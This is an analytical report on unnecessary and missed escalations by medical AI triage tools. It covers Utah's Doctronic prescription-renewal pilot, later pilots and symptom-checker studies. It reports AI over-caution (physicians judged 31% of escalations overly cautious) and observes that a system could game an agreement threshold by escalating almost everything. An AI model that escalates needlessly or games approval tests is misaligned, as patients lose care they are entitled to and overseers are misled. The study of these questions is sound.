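| 2 | 78 | 20 | 79% | 0.05 |

Researchers call this drop the kappa paradox. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians gave identical scores 83–87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.00 to 0.18. The paper attributes the low values to how often the physicians agreed, which is plausible because they nearly always approved what they were checking and never differed by much.

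A low kappa can reflect a real problem in how clinicians judge unnecessary escalations. In the second row, at least one clinician called 22 escalations unnecessary, but both agreed on only two of them. The unnecessary share is 2% if the service requires both clinicians to agree, 12% if it uses only one clinician's judgments, and 22% if it counts every escalation that either clinician called unnecessary. The overall agreement of 80% doesn't show this range, so a service should publish the counts as well as kappa.

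### How often clinicians agree with each other

Because clinicians can disagree, a fair test compares the AI's agreement with clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with one another. In the Sentinel study, pairs of clinicians chose the same level for 59.7% of readings on average, and Sentinel matched individual clinicians on 62.1%. In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. The triage-format study reports a kappa of 0.81 between its clinician and the AI judges, but it had only one clinician, so it can't show whether a second would have agreed with the first more closely than the judges did.

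AI judges and physicians must also be measured against the same standard. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), an AI judge had a kappa of 0.91 with the majority vote of three physicians, while pairs of physicians had kappas of 0.54 to 0.61. This doesn't prove that the AI judge was more reliable than a physician, because a majority vote removes many individual errors and is easier to match than a single physician's verdicts. If each pair of physicians on a panel of three agrees on 80% of yes-or-no verdicts, each physician will agree with the panel's majority on 90% of them, partly because their own vote helps to form it.

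Kim and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each clinician with the other two who had graded the same reading, and then comparing Sentinel with the same pairs. By this test, the six clinicians over-triaged 5.2% to 33.6% of readings, averaging about 16%, and Sentinel over-triaged 18.9%, so it was only slightly more cautious than a typical clinician in the group. But the test excludes every reading on which the other two disagreed, which removed 36% to 46% of each clinician's cases, so it provides little evidence about the hardest ones.

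### A minimal record for each escalation

A service can revisit these choices only if it keeps the details of each case. Five entries are enough for most of the checks above. The example continues the invented case of the patient with the bruise.

| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The rule or risk estimate that caused the escalation | Patient reported bruising while taking clopidogrel |
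| Information missing | What the AI did not know that could have changed its decision | Cause of the bruise |
| Verdict and reason | Each reviewer's judgment, and what the reviewer could see | Reasonable at the time; unnecessary once the doctor knew the cause |
| Time to decision | Time from the patient's request to the clinician's decision | 15 minutes |
| Outcome | What happened to the patient, and when someone checked | No bleeding after eight days |

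The trigger shows which rules most often cause unnecessary escalations. When two AI models sorted Sentinel's 105 over-triaged readings, they linked 25 to large swings in blood pressure and about 15 to a lack of recent contact with a clinician. Sentinel's instructions prohibited escalating for lack of contact alone, so a developer could examine those cases before changing the threshold for everyone. The missing information shows where asking the patient another question might have avoided the escalation.

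A service could record reviewers' verdicts on a form adapted from *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). The form covers both whether escalation was required and whether it took place, so reviewers can also use it for a sample of the cases that the AI handled itself. The service should keep each reviewer's first verdict, even if the reviewers later reach a joint decision, so that it can calculate how often they agreed.

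The time to decision should include the wait as well as the consultation. If nobody followed up with the patient, the outcome should be recorded as "unknown", because recording it as "no harm" would make the escalation look unnecessary without evidence.

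## The Utah prescription-renewal pilot

Doctronic's pilot in Utah has measured unnecessary escalation in a working service. The state lets the company's chatbot renew common prescriptions, and in the first phase a physician checks every decision. In the first five months, physicians judged 31% of the chatbot's escalations overly cautious and wanted more information on 9% of the renewals it recommended. For every 100 requests, that is about nine unnecessary escalations and six or seven renewals on which physicians wanted more information. State officials welcome the caution for now, and Doctronic says it can make the chatbot less cautious. The state's Medical Licensing Board wanted the pilot suspended.

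### What the agreement allows

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* dates from October 2025. All three parties signed it, although it is titled a draft. The state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic for 12 months if the company keeps to the terms. Patients keep the right to sue.

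The chatbot may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it and it is on a list of about 190 drugs, which includes hay-fever tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The chatbot may not start a new drug or change a dose.

Before answering any medical questions, the patient proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. If the software can't match the two, it tells her it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. This is a refusal, because no clinician receives the case. If the names match, Doctronic looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

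The chatbot also asks about her reason for taking the drug, side effects, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses, and recent laboratory tests. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or escalates to a clinician.

Under part 3B of the company's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, patients and pharmacists can request escalation, and three things trigger it automatically: clinical complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds", conflicting information, and signs that the drug may be causing complications. The agreement does not give the thresholds, so it does not show how cautious the chatbot should be.

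### Three phases and a monthly report

Part 3C sets out three review phases. The first covers 250 patients before their renewals reach a pharmacy, the second covers 1,000 patients afterwards, and the third uses monthly samples. In the first two phases, physicians judge whether each decision was appropriate and how well the chatbot took the patient's history, screened for drug interactions and reasoned about symptoms. In the third phase, Doctronic must analyse its escalated cases every quarter.

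Fierce Healthcare instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. If that is the plan, physicians would review about 100 patients' renewals in that phase rather than 1,000, and would find far fewer of the chatbot's mistakes.

The state has since changed the rule for leaving the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has given its approval. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had already described a separate count for each class of drugs in January 2026, so Doctronic may have worked this way from the start. The new rule is safer because, under a single count of 250, most of the evidence could have come from blood-pressure and cholesterol tablets, and the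 chatbot could have begun renewing clopidogrel on its own after physicians had checked only a handful of such requests. The agreement lists at least nine classes of drugs, and if those are the groups, physicians will check more than 2,000 prescriptions before the last group advances.

Every month, Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physicians agreed with each kind of decision. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. The agreement seems to use "denied" for escalated requests, which may be why Fierce Healthcare called them denials. The agreement doesn't define the word, so the count could also include patients the software turned away because it couldn't confirm their identity.

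The agreement also names several benchmarks without giving numbers for them. One is the share of eligible requests that the AI approves. A high share could come from a chatbot that sorts requests well or from one that escalates too little, and the agreement doesn't specify what share would be good.

### The first five months

The state published a data sheet on the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%, for reasons that included complications and the need for new laboratory tests. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations. Per 100 requests, this gives:

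| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | 65.5 | 6.5 (contested renewals) | 72 |
| **AI escalated** | 19.3 | 8.7 (unnecessary escalations) | 28 |
| **Total** | 84.8 | 15.2 | 100 |

Overall, physicians agreed with the AI in 85% of cases. That figure would be the same if the AI had made no unnecessary escalations but had recommended 15 renewals that physicians questioned, which would be much more worrying. The agreement requires separate rates, which distinguish between these situations.

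Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The precision of the 31% figure depends heavily on that number. If the AI had handled 250 requests, it would have escalated 70 of them, and the true share of overly cautious escalations could range from about 22% to 43%. With 1,000 requests, the range would be about 26% to 37%. The state's FAQ page, which also covers the later pilots, has no newer results for Doctronic.

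The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so the figures leave out problems the chatbot never uncovered, such as the metformin patient's declining kidney function in the earlier example. The state has started an independent review.

### How many cases the AI missed

The data sheet doesn't give a missed-escalation rate. To calculate one, we have to assume that the AI should have escalated the contested renewals. The physicians who contested renewals wanted more information, such as confirmatory laboratory results, and the AI itself escalates some requests because they need new tests. So it seems that, by the system's own standards, many of these cases should have gone to a doctor. However, a request for more information doesn't mean that the renewal was wrong, and in some cases one more question from the chatbot might have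 been enough.

On this assumption, 25.8 of every 100 requests needed a physician (the 19.3 escalations that physicians endorsed plus the 6.5 contested renewals). The AI missed 6.5 of these 25.8, or 25%.

A second physician then reviewed the contested renewals. Fierce Healthcare reports that either the first or the second physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so the second physicians must have approved about two-thirds of the renewals the first had questioned. This leaves 2.2 renewals per 100 requests still contested and lowers the missed-escalation rate to 10%.

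The published figures include no such second opinion on the disputed escalations, though there may have been one. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) promises further review of "any cases of disagreement" between the AI and a clinician, which ought to include escalations that a physician considered overly cautious. But the 31% appears to be based on the first physicians' verdicts. The last column below shows the result if second physicians had overturned two-thirds of those verdicts as well.

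| Per 100 requests | First physician only | Second look at renewals | Second look at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested renewals | 6.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Unnecessary escalations | 8.7 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| Cases that needed a physician | 25.8 | 21.5 | 27.3 |
| Missed-escalation rate | 25% | 10% | 8% |
| Unnecessary share | 31% | 31% | 10% |
| False escalation rate | 12% | 11% | 4% |

The last column is only an illustration, because nobody has published how second physicians would judge the escalations. It shows that the AI may look over-cautious partly because its renewals got a second review but its escalations did not.

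The second review also covered only renewals that the first physician had questioned, so it could lower the number of contested renewals but not raise it. Second physicians would probably have questioned a few of the 65.5 approved renewals if they had read them. Questioning just 3% would have raised the number of renewals questioned by at least one physician from 6.5 to about 8.5.

### Is the AI over-cautious?

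The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, describes the system as "generally showing overcaution, which is good". By number of cases this is true, with 8.7 unnecessary escalations for every 6.5 contested renewals. But the two errors don't do equal harm. The contested renewals are the bigger problem if each is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as an unnecessary escalation. After the second look, that threshold rises to four times.

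The break-even rule from decision theory gives a similar answer. If 9% of the renewals that the AI recommends are errors, at least some of them carried an error risk of 9% or more. Renewing those without a doctor makes sense only if an uncaught error is at most about 11 times as bad as a consultation. With a 3% error rate, the limit is about 33 times. For a blood thinner, many people would consider an uncaught error more than 33 times as bad as a consultation and want the AI to escalate more.

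For most of the drugs on the list, the ratio is probably much lower, and the limited evidence on harm is reassuring. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic used a published scale to rate the cases in which its AI and the clinicians disagreed, and put the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". The company made these ratings itself, during a period when physicians approved every prescription, so the ratings are weak evidence of what would happen to patients without that check.

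The slides also claim that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. Testing this would require two physicians to judge the same random set of requests independently. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish such a comparison every quarter, but neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare reports one from the data sheet. Doctronic's physicians often disagreed in the second look at contested renewals, but it covered only cases that one of them had already questioned.

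### The state and the company

The AI office welcomes over-caution in a new system and wrote of reducing it that "we aren't rushing to see that happen". According to its FAQ page, companies must treat an escalation as a sign that the tool is working correctly, and the office writes its agreements so that "a company gains nothing by escalating less".

The Doctronic agreement probably doesn't achieve this. According to the same page, patients in any active pilot can have a free consultation with a physician on request, so the company probably has to pay for a doctor's time when the chatbot escalates. The rule for leaving the first phase may create another incentive not to escalate. A group of medicines advances after 250 filled prescriptions, and a chatbot that recommends renewal for 90% of requests will reach that number sooner than one that recommends it for 60%, unless prescriptions that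 a doctor renews after an escalation also count. The office must also approve the move, which weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious decisions. Whether that would be safe depends on how the company does it. If it turned a third of the escalations, about nine per 100 requests, into renewals, and the AI could not distinguish the ones physicians would consider necessary, about six of the nine would be cases that needed a doctor, and the number of missed escalations would double. If the company instead identified the triggers that cause most of the needless escalations and had the chatbot ask a better question in those cases, it could avoid many needless escalations without missing more necessary ones. The first phase is the best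 time to try this, because physicians still see every request and would catch the new mistakes before a patient took any tablets.

Becker's Hospital Review quotes Oskowitz as calling Doctronic's system "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The main evidence in the company's proposal is a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both founders co-wrote the study. It covers the diagnosis and treatment of new complaints, so it can't show whether the AI passes the right renewals to a doctor.

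### The Medical Licensing Board

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that the board had heard of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need to change, side effects or interactions may have appeared, or the drug may no longer work. They warned that patients who keep refilling without this reassessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

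Taken literally, that argument changes the reference standard to one in which every request needs a clinician. None of the 28 escalations per 100 requests would then be unnecessary, and all 72 recommended renewals would become missed escalations once physicians stopped checking them. The *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, similarly rejects the idea that renewal is an administrative task with little risk.

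The state replied the next day, refusing to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every refill decision. It also objected that the board members had acted outside a public meeting. The Utah Department of Commerce said the AI already carries out a full assessment that mirrors a clinician's reasoning. The state invited the board to examine the escalation figures and agreement rates as they came in.

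The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the members present on 21 May, including two who had not signed the letter, voted unanimously to ratify it. They also voted to meet with the AI office to discuss how to regulate such pilots. The chair, Alan Smith, said that an AI's interpretation is only as good as the information it has, and that patients may leave out part of their medical history. The office has since set up a working group with the board.

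The state's strongest reply to the board is that ordinary practice doesn't meet the board's standard either. In a May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that busy practices often handle renewals in a queue, where a covering clinician approves each request after only a limited look at recent tests or changes in the patient's health. Utah pharmacists may also give an emergency supply of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. The office concedes that little national data exists on how carefully clinicians review renewals. Without that data, we can't tell whether the AI's 72 recommendations per 100 requests would be safer or less safe than current practice.

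### Scholars' concerns

Academic critics have focused on accountability and on what happens after the first phase. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if prescribing errors injure patients. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an AI after a customer has accepted it, without the scrutiny the first version received. The state's slides list Mello among its advisers on healthcare AI.

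Her second warning applies to escalation. The office must approve any amendment to Doctronic's proposal in writing, but the proposal doesn't contain the escalation thresholds, so the company may be able to raise them and send fewer patients to a doctor without amending the proposal. The monthly reports would show the fall in the escalation rate only after the change, and during the third phase few physicians would be checking the renewals that were no longer escalated. The state could address this by requiring Doctronic to report every threshold change and return to full review for a time afterwards.

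Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Health Affairs* that AI systems that work like clinicians need something like a licence, with common standards for deciding when they are ready to practise. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that a March analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* found that Utah had set meaningful guardrails but found little evidence from before the launch.

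### Health records that the AI can't see

Some of the AI's unnecessary and missed escalations probably come from missing information. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it does not reliably show test results, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergies, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. For example, the chatbot might escalate a renewal because it lacks the result of a kidney test the patient had at a hospital two months ago, and the doctor then finds the result and renews the prescription. Access to the record would prevent that escalation. It would also have led the chatbot to escalate the metformin patient, whose declining kidney function it missed. Better information is therefore one of the few changes that could reduce both kinds of error.

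The AI office's memo considers whether to make such access a condition of the pilot. It compares three options:

- **Option A:** Doctronic may renew only if it can retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agrees to a free telehealth appointment.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these on the first or second visit, and record the reason if the patient declines.
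- **Option C:** Nothing changes.

The office recommends Option B. It objects to Option A mainly because that option would shut out people who have no record to retrieve and don't want an appointment. Option A would also escalate everyone else without a record to a doctor, whatever their answers. Most of those appointments might find no problem, but a doctor would see every patient whose history is unknown.

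The memo argues that Option B is safe enough because the riskiest drugs are already off the list, conventional services often renew prescriptions with no more information, and the pilot will produce useful data. On the first point, the memo says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine, and the memo mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin. The memo also relies on physicians reviewing every renewal, which happens only in the first phase. On the second point, it acknowledges that comparisons with emergency departments and pharmacies are "not a complete defense", because staff there can see and talk to the patient and because past records matter most in long-term treatment.

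For some drugs, the memo proposes fixed appointments in addition to the screening questions. A patient on clopidogrel would get a 30-day supply at first, see a physician after about 90 days, and then have a physician's review twice a year, with current laboratory results on file. Long-term users of the steroid prednisone would see a physician after 60 days and then every quarter. These visits would take place even if the patient's answers raised no concern. If Doctronic counted them as escalations, its escalation rate would rise even though the AI had become no more cautious, so the monthly reports should list them separately.

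It isn't clear how much of this the state has adopted. Its slides mention improved requirements on health records, but the only contract changes listed on the FAQ page are the new rule for leaving the first phase and the removal of the drugs butalbital and flecainide.

### The later pilots

Utah has since approved several more pilots. Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* reports on three others, which the state announced together. August AI renews prescriptions, as Doctronic does, but with outside evaluators, closer links to health records and a new formula for judging which drugs are too risky. Nolla Health treats mild and moderate acne, and Expect Fitness offers physical therapy to women after childbirth. The state also signed broader agreements with two large health systems,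 Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, which will test AI tools and report their findings.

The newer agreements put numbers on the agreement rates that Doctronic's left open:

| Pilot | Review in the first phase | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | One physician | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion Health | One physician | More than 98% |
| Nolla Health | Two physicians, independently | At least 95%, and no missed "hard stops" |

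A hard stop is a fixed rule that takes a case away from the AI. The Utah Department of Commerce lists the triggers for Legion's hard stops, including suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy and a patient's request for a person. Legion must reach more than 99% agreement over the next 1,000 requests before the state lets it move to monthly samples.

Doctronic's 91% agreement on renewals would fail both numerical tests. Its 97% agreement after the second look would pass Nolla's test but fail Legion's. If the tests also covered escalations, Doctronic's overall rate of 85% would fall well short of both.

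A high threshold that covers only approved requests rewards caution. Suppose Doctronic's AI had also escalated its ten least certain renewals per 100 requests, and these included six of the 6.5 that physicians contested. Agreement on the remaining 62 renewals would rise to 99%, enough for Legion's first threshold, but there would be four more unnecessary escalations. That may be a worthwhile trade-off in a new service. But a company could pass the same test by escalating almost everything, so the state also needs to look at the escalations. Legion's monthly reports must include the numbers of accepted and denied renewals and the rates of agreement with physicians, as Doctronic's do.

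For Nolla Health and Expect Fitness, the state's FAQ page describes monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports. These cover agreement rates, escalation rates, complaints and a log of hard stops. The companies must report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then resume reviewing every case. Outside auditors will examine the AI's decisions. The state could use the escalation rate and separate agreement rates to repeat the arithmetic above for each pilot. The requirement that no hard stops be missed directly checks for one kind of missed escalation, but only where a written rule applies.

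The figures listed on the FAQ page don't include how long escalated patients wait for a decision. When the Doctronic pilot launched, the state promised to track how promptly patients get their medicines, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Three months in, the AI office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. For Legion, TechRepublic reports that urgent reviews should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. That could mean three working days, and the limit doesn't cover the wait in the queue for a clinician's decision.

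Doctronic's own agreement runs until October 2026. The FAQ page describes any continuation as a decision that the office still has to make.

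## Studies of services in use: what happens to patients sent on unnecessarily

Researchers have tested symptom checkers on real patients and found that the tools often recommend more care than a clinician thinks necessary. They know much less about what those patients do next. In a few studies, researchers asked patients whether they intended to follow the advice, and in fewer they checked whether patients did. None of the studies below measured whether an unnecessary visit or referral delayed anyone's treatment.

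### Four studies with four definitions

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found four prospective studies of triage tools that patients had used in ordinary primary care. Over-triage ranged from 8% to 29% and under-triage from 2% to 17.2%. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, so the results may not hold for chatbots built on language models.

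| Study | Possible answers | Reference standard | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, health centres | Several levels of urgency | Nurse's assessment | 29% | 17.2% |
| Canada, emergency departments and family practices | Hospital, family doctor or home | Doctor's diagnosis and treatment | 27% | 2% |
| Netherlands, out-of-hours clinic | Contact a doctor or don't | Nurse on the telephone | 8% | 11% |
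| United States, COVID-19 tool | Emergency or not | Whether the patient went to an emergency department within 48 hours | Not reported | 2 of 16 emergency visits |

The Finnish tool could over-triage a patient by a single step on a long scale, while the Dutch app could over-triage only by telling someone to contact a doctor when the nurse would not have. In *Self-triage for acute primary care via a smartphone application*, Verzantvoort, Teunis and colleagues (2018) also had the nurses apply the same national triage rules that the app was built on, which probably increased agreement. Their 8% is a share of all 126 users whom a nurse phoned. The nurses judged that 39 of those users did not need a doctor, and the app sent 10 of the 39 to one, a false escalation rate of 26%.

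In the Canadian study, *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage* (Chan, Lai and colleagues, 2021), over-triage rates differed greatly between two groups of patients using the same software. It over-triaged to hospital 27% of the 281 emergency department patients but only 7% of the 300 family practice patients. Among patients who did not need urgent treatment, it would have sent 40% of the emergency department group to hospital and 8% of the family practice group. Chan and colleagues suspect that people who go to an emergency department report more severe symptoms. Alamoudi and colleagues use the 27% figure, although their review is about primary care.

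The American study used patients' own behaviour as the standard for whether they had needed emergency care. A patient who ignored good advice and stayed at home would therefore count as not having needed it.

Alamoudi and colleagues combined three of the studies in an exploratory analysis. The average over-triage rate was 12%, but the true figure could lie between 1% and 61%. When they reduced every scale to two levels, professional care or self-care, the range narrowed to between 5% and 19%. Differences between the scales therefore explain part of the variation, but even the narrower range is too wide to use for planning a service. Riboli-Sasco and colleagues judged their 14 studies too different to combine.

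### Ada in a German emergency department

Ada, a symptom checker that patients normally use at home, had the highest over-triage rate among these studies. *Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients* (Cotte, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) compared Ada's advice with the triage nurse's rating for 378 people who entered their symptoms in a hospital waiting room in Marburg. Ada over-triaged 57.1% of them, under-triaged 8.9% and matched the nurse for 33.9%. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the app.

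Ada has eight levels of advice, from calling an ambulance to self-care. The nurses used the Manchester Triage System, which has five levels, and the study left out patients in the top two. The researchers had to decide which of Ada's levels matched each of the remaining three. Most patients were in the "standard" category, which means a doctor should see them within 90 minutes. For these patients, the researchers accepted advice to see a family doctor the same day or within two to three days. They counted advice to see one within four hours as over-triage, even though the hospital aimed to have a doctor see these patients sooner than that.

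This rule alone accounts for 179 of the 216 over-triaged patients. Other rules give very different results from the same advice:

| What counts as over-triage | Patients | Share of 378 |
|---|---|---|
| Published rule | 216 | 57% |
| Same rule, but "emergency department" and "family doctor within four hours" are acceptable for standard patients | 105 | 28% |
| Only advice to call an ambulance | 96 | 25% |
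| Advice to see a doctor when the nurse's rating did not require one | 0 | 0% |

The last row uses the Dutch study's two-level scale and is zero because every patient in the department was due to see a doctor. The second row is probably the fairest measure. Ada told 68 of the standard patients to call an ambulance, which was almost certainly over-triage because they had all walked in.

Meer, Rahm and colleagues (2024), in *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, tested a Swiss symptom checker on 2,543 patients at a hospital in Baden. Independent doctors read each patient's symptoms and chose a range of acceptable urgency levels instead of a single correct one, which allowed for reasonable disagreement. The tool told 68% of patients that their treatment could not wait, but its advice was more urgent than the acceptable range for 17.7%. The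 lead researcher founded the company that makes the tool.

In both hospitals, doctors took a second look only at patients the software had under-triaged, as happened with the contested renewals in Utah. In Baden, further review cut the number of under-triaged patients from 210 to 50, and the final panel did not unanimously consider any of the 50 cases dangerous. Nobody reviewed the 450 over-triaged patients again, so some of the advice they received may have been reasonable too.

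Reporting only safety can also hide over-triage. Cotte and colleagues describe Ada's advice as safe for 94.7% of patients, a figure that includes everyone it over-triaged. *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App* (Accorsi, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) later cites an emergency-department trial, apparently this one, as showing that a symptom checker's advice matched the nurse's in about 95% of cases.

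### Whether patients follow over-cautious advice

Unnecessary advice to see a clinician takes up the clinician's time only if the patient follows it. The Marburg and Canadian researchers did not show patients the advice, so we can't tell from their studies how many would have followed it.

Verzantvoort and colleagues surveyed 4,456 users of the Dutch app and found that 65% planned to follow its advice. The share was 75% among those told to contact their own doctor, 61% among those told to contact the out-of-hours clinic, and lowest, at 56%, among those told to wait and see. A less cautious app may therefore save fewer consultations than its developer expects, because many patients who get reassuring advice don't plan to follow it.

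The study reports that six of the ten over-triaged users (60%) intended to follow the advice they received. Alamoudi and colleagues take this as a sign that over-triage may lead to unnecessary care, which is plausible, but ten users is a small sample.

Other studies asked users what they had done. *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker* cites a sample of nearly 500 people in which three in four followed the advice, regardless of its urgency. A review by Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues (2019), *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, includes a much smaller group, in which 20 of 35 users said they had followed the advice. It also describes a pilot of an online service in England's NHS where people told to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department tended to choose primary care or self-care instead. If that is typical,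 unnecessary advice to seek emergency care causes fewer unnecessary visits than its frequency suggests. Patients may also learn to ignore the same advice when they need it.

The American COVID-19 tool provides some evidence of what patients actually do. According to Alamoudi and colleagues, 53% of the patients it classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours. Other figures in their review imply that about 150 did not go and 14 did, which would put the share above 90%, so the exact share is unclear. Neither figure distinguishes patients who ignored the advice from those who got better or found care elsewhere.

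Some patients also seek more care than they are told to. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls to an English telephone advice line with hospital records and found that 11% of patients went to an emergency department after being told to care for themselves or seek primary care. These callers spoke to a person, and patients might trust a chatbot's reassurance even less.

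### Asking the app again

Patients who don't like the advice can also start over. Accorsi and colleagues studied 62,006 people who used a Brazilian private hospital's app to request urgent care. The app asks about symptoms and recommends either an emergency department or a video consultation. Its designers deliberately made it sensitive to warning signs, and 58.7% of completed runs ended with advice to go to an emergency department.

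Of the users, 37% stopped after one run, 28% completed four or more, and one person completed 63. People whose first result was the emergency department were more likely to start again than those offered a video consultation. Some may have had several symptoms or chosen the wrong one at first, but others were probably looking for answers that would get them a video consultation.

This behaviour can spare a patient with a harmless headache an unnecessary trip, but a patient with a dangerous one may also learn which symptom not to mention. The video doctor can still catch some of these cases. Doctors sent 13.7% of patients who reached a video consultation to an emergency department. Repeated runs also mean that the app's 58.7% isn't a share of patients, because one person who receives the same emergency advice five times is counted five times.

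### Estimates of extra care

Two studies estimate how symptom checkers would change the use of services, and both assume that every patient does as the software advises.

In *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021) entered 50 written cases into 12 symptom checkers and assigned each piece of advice the average British cost of the service it recommended. They report that 51% of the answers called for more resources than national guidelines did. This is hard to reconcile with their accuracy results, in which 112 of 449 answers (25%) were too urgent. For emergencies, they count extra resources in 73 of 149 answers, though only one was too urgent.

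The result for minor complaints is more reliable because the two sets of figures agree to within one case. When patients could have looked after themselves, 52% of answers recommended a health service, and about four in five of those recommended primary care.

Chan and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that hospital visits would have fallen by 55% if everyone in their emergency-department group had followed the software's advice. But the software would also have sent 47 of the 300 family-practice patients to hospital, and the 55% does not include these additional visits. One of the 47 had an emergency, 26 had urgent problems that a family doctor could also have handled, and 20 did not need urgent care. The reduction also carries a risk, because the software would have sent home eight people with urgent problems, most of them with fractures or other injuries.

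The same study shows why an over-triage rate can't be converted directly into extra visits. The 76 emergency-department patients whom the software wrongly directed to hospital were already there. Its advice would not have added a single visit. What matters is the difference between what patients do after the advice and what they would have done without it:

extra visits = patients advised × (share who go after the advice − share who would have gone anyway).

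Suppose a symptom checker tells 52 of 100 people with minor complaints to see a doctor and 48 to stay at home, and that 65% of the first group and 33% of the second then go. If 40% of each group would have gone without the software, it adds about 13 visits in the first group and prevents about 3 in the second, a net increase of about 10. If 60% would have gone anyway, it adds about 3 and prevents about 13, so visits fall by about 10. The same over-cautious software can therefore increase or reduce the load on a service, depending on how many people would have gone without it, which neither study measured.

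### Delays and harm to other patients

We know even less about whether extra visits lead to harm. In theory, one extra case in a service near full capacity can add hours to other patients' waits, but none of these studies timed those waits. Alamoudi and colleagues found no study that followed patients over time or graded the severity of any harm. One of the four studies, set during the COVID-19 surge in the United States, did report that patients reached appropriate care sooner.

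Accorsi and colleagues mention that systematic reviews have found no evidence that symptom checkers' caution makes patients less safe. This is weak reassurance because most of the studies they reviewed were designed to compare advice with a reference standard. Such studies could not have detected whether a patient waited longer because someone else had been sent to a clinician unnecessarily.

Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, defend a cautious approach. They point out that symptom checkers can't examine patients or notice how they look or sound, and often have no access to their medical history. They also cite evidence of what may happen as these tools become less cautious. In 2015, symptom checkers made 2.8 over-triage errors for every under-triage error. By 2020 the two were almost equally common, but the tools still missed 40% of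 emergencies. Some of them worked for companies that make symptom checkers or online consultation software, though their argument doesn't depend on that. However, they found no data on the consequences of symptom checkers' errors, so they can't show that the extra caution does more good than harm.

### Retinal images that the software can't grade

Screening software can also escalate patients because it has too little information to assess them. Programs that screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, need a clear photograph of the back of the eye. If the photograph is too dark or blurred, a clinic will usually refer the patient to an eye specialist, even though nobody has seen any sign of disease.

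Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described this problem in 2020 after observing one such program in 11 clinics in Thailand. It rejected about a fifth of 1,838 images, many of which nurses had taken in poorly lit rooms. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and another day off work.

*Validation of an Automated Screening System for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports a lower share of patients with unclear photographs, 11.6% of 3,520 people at 10 primary-care centres. That is about 400 people, compared with 82 who had sight-threatening retinopathy. If the centres referred everyone in both groups, they would send on about five patients with unclear photographs for every one whose sight was at risk.

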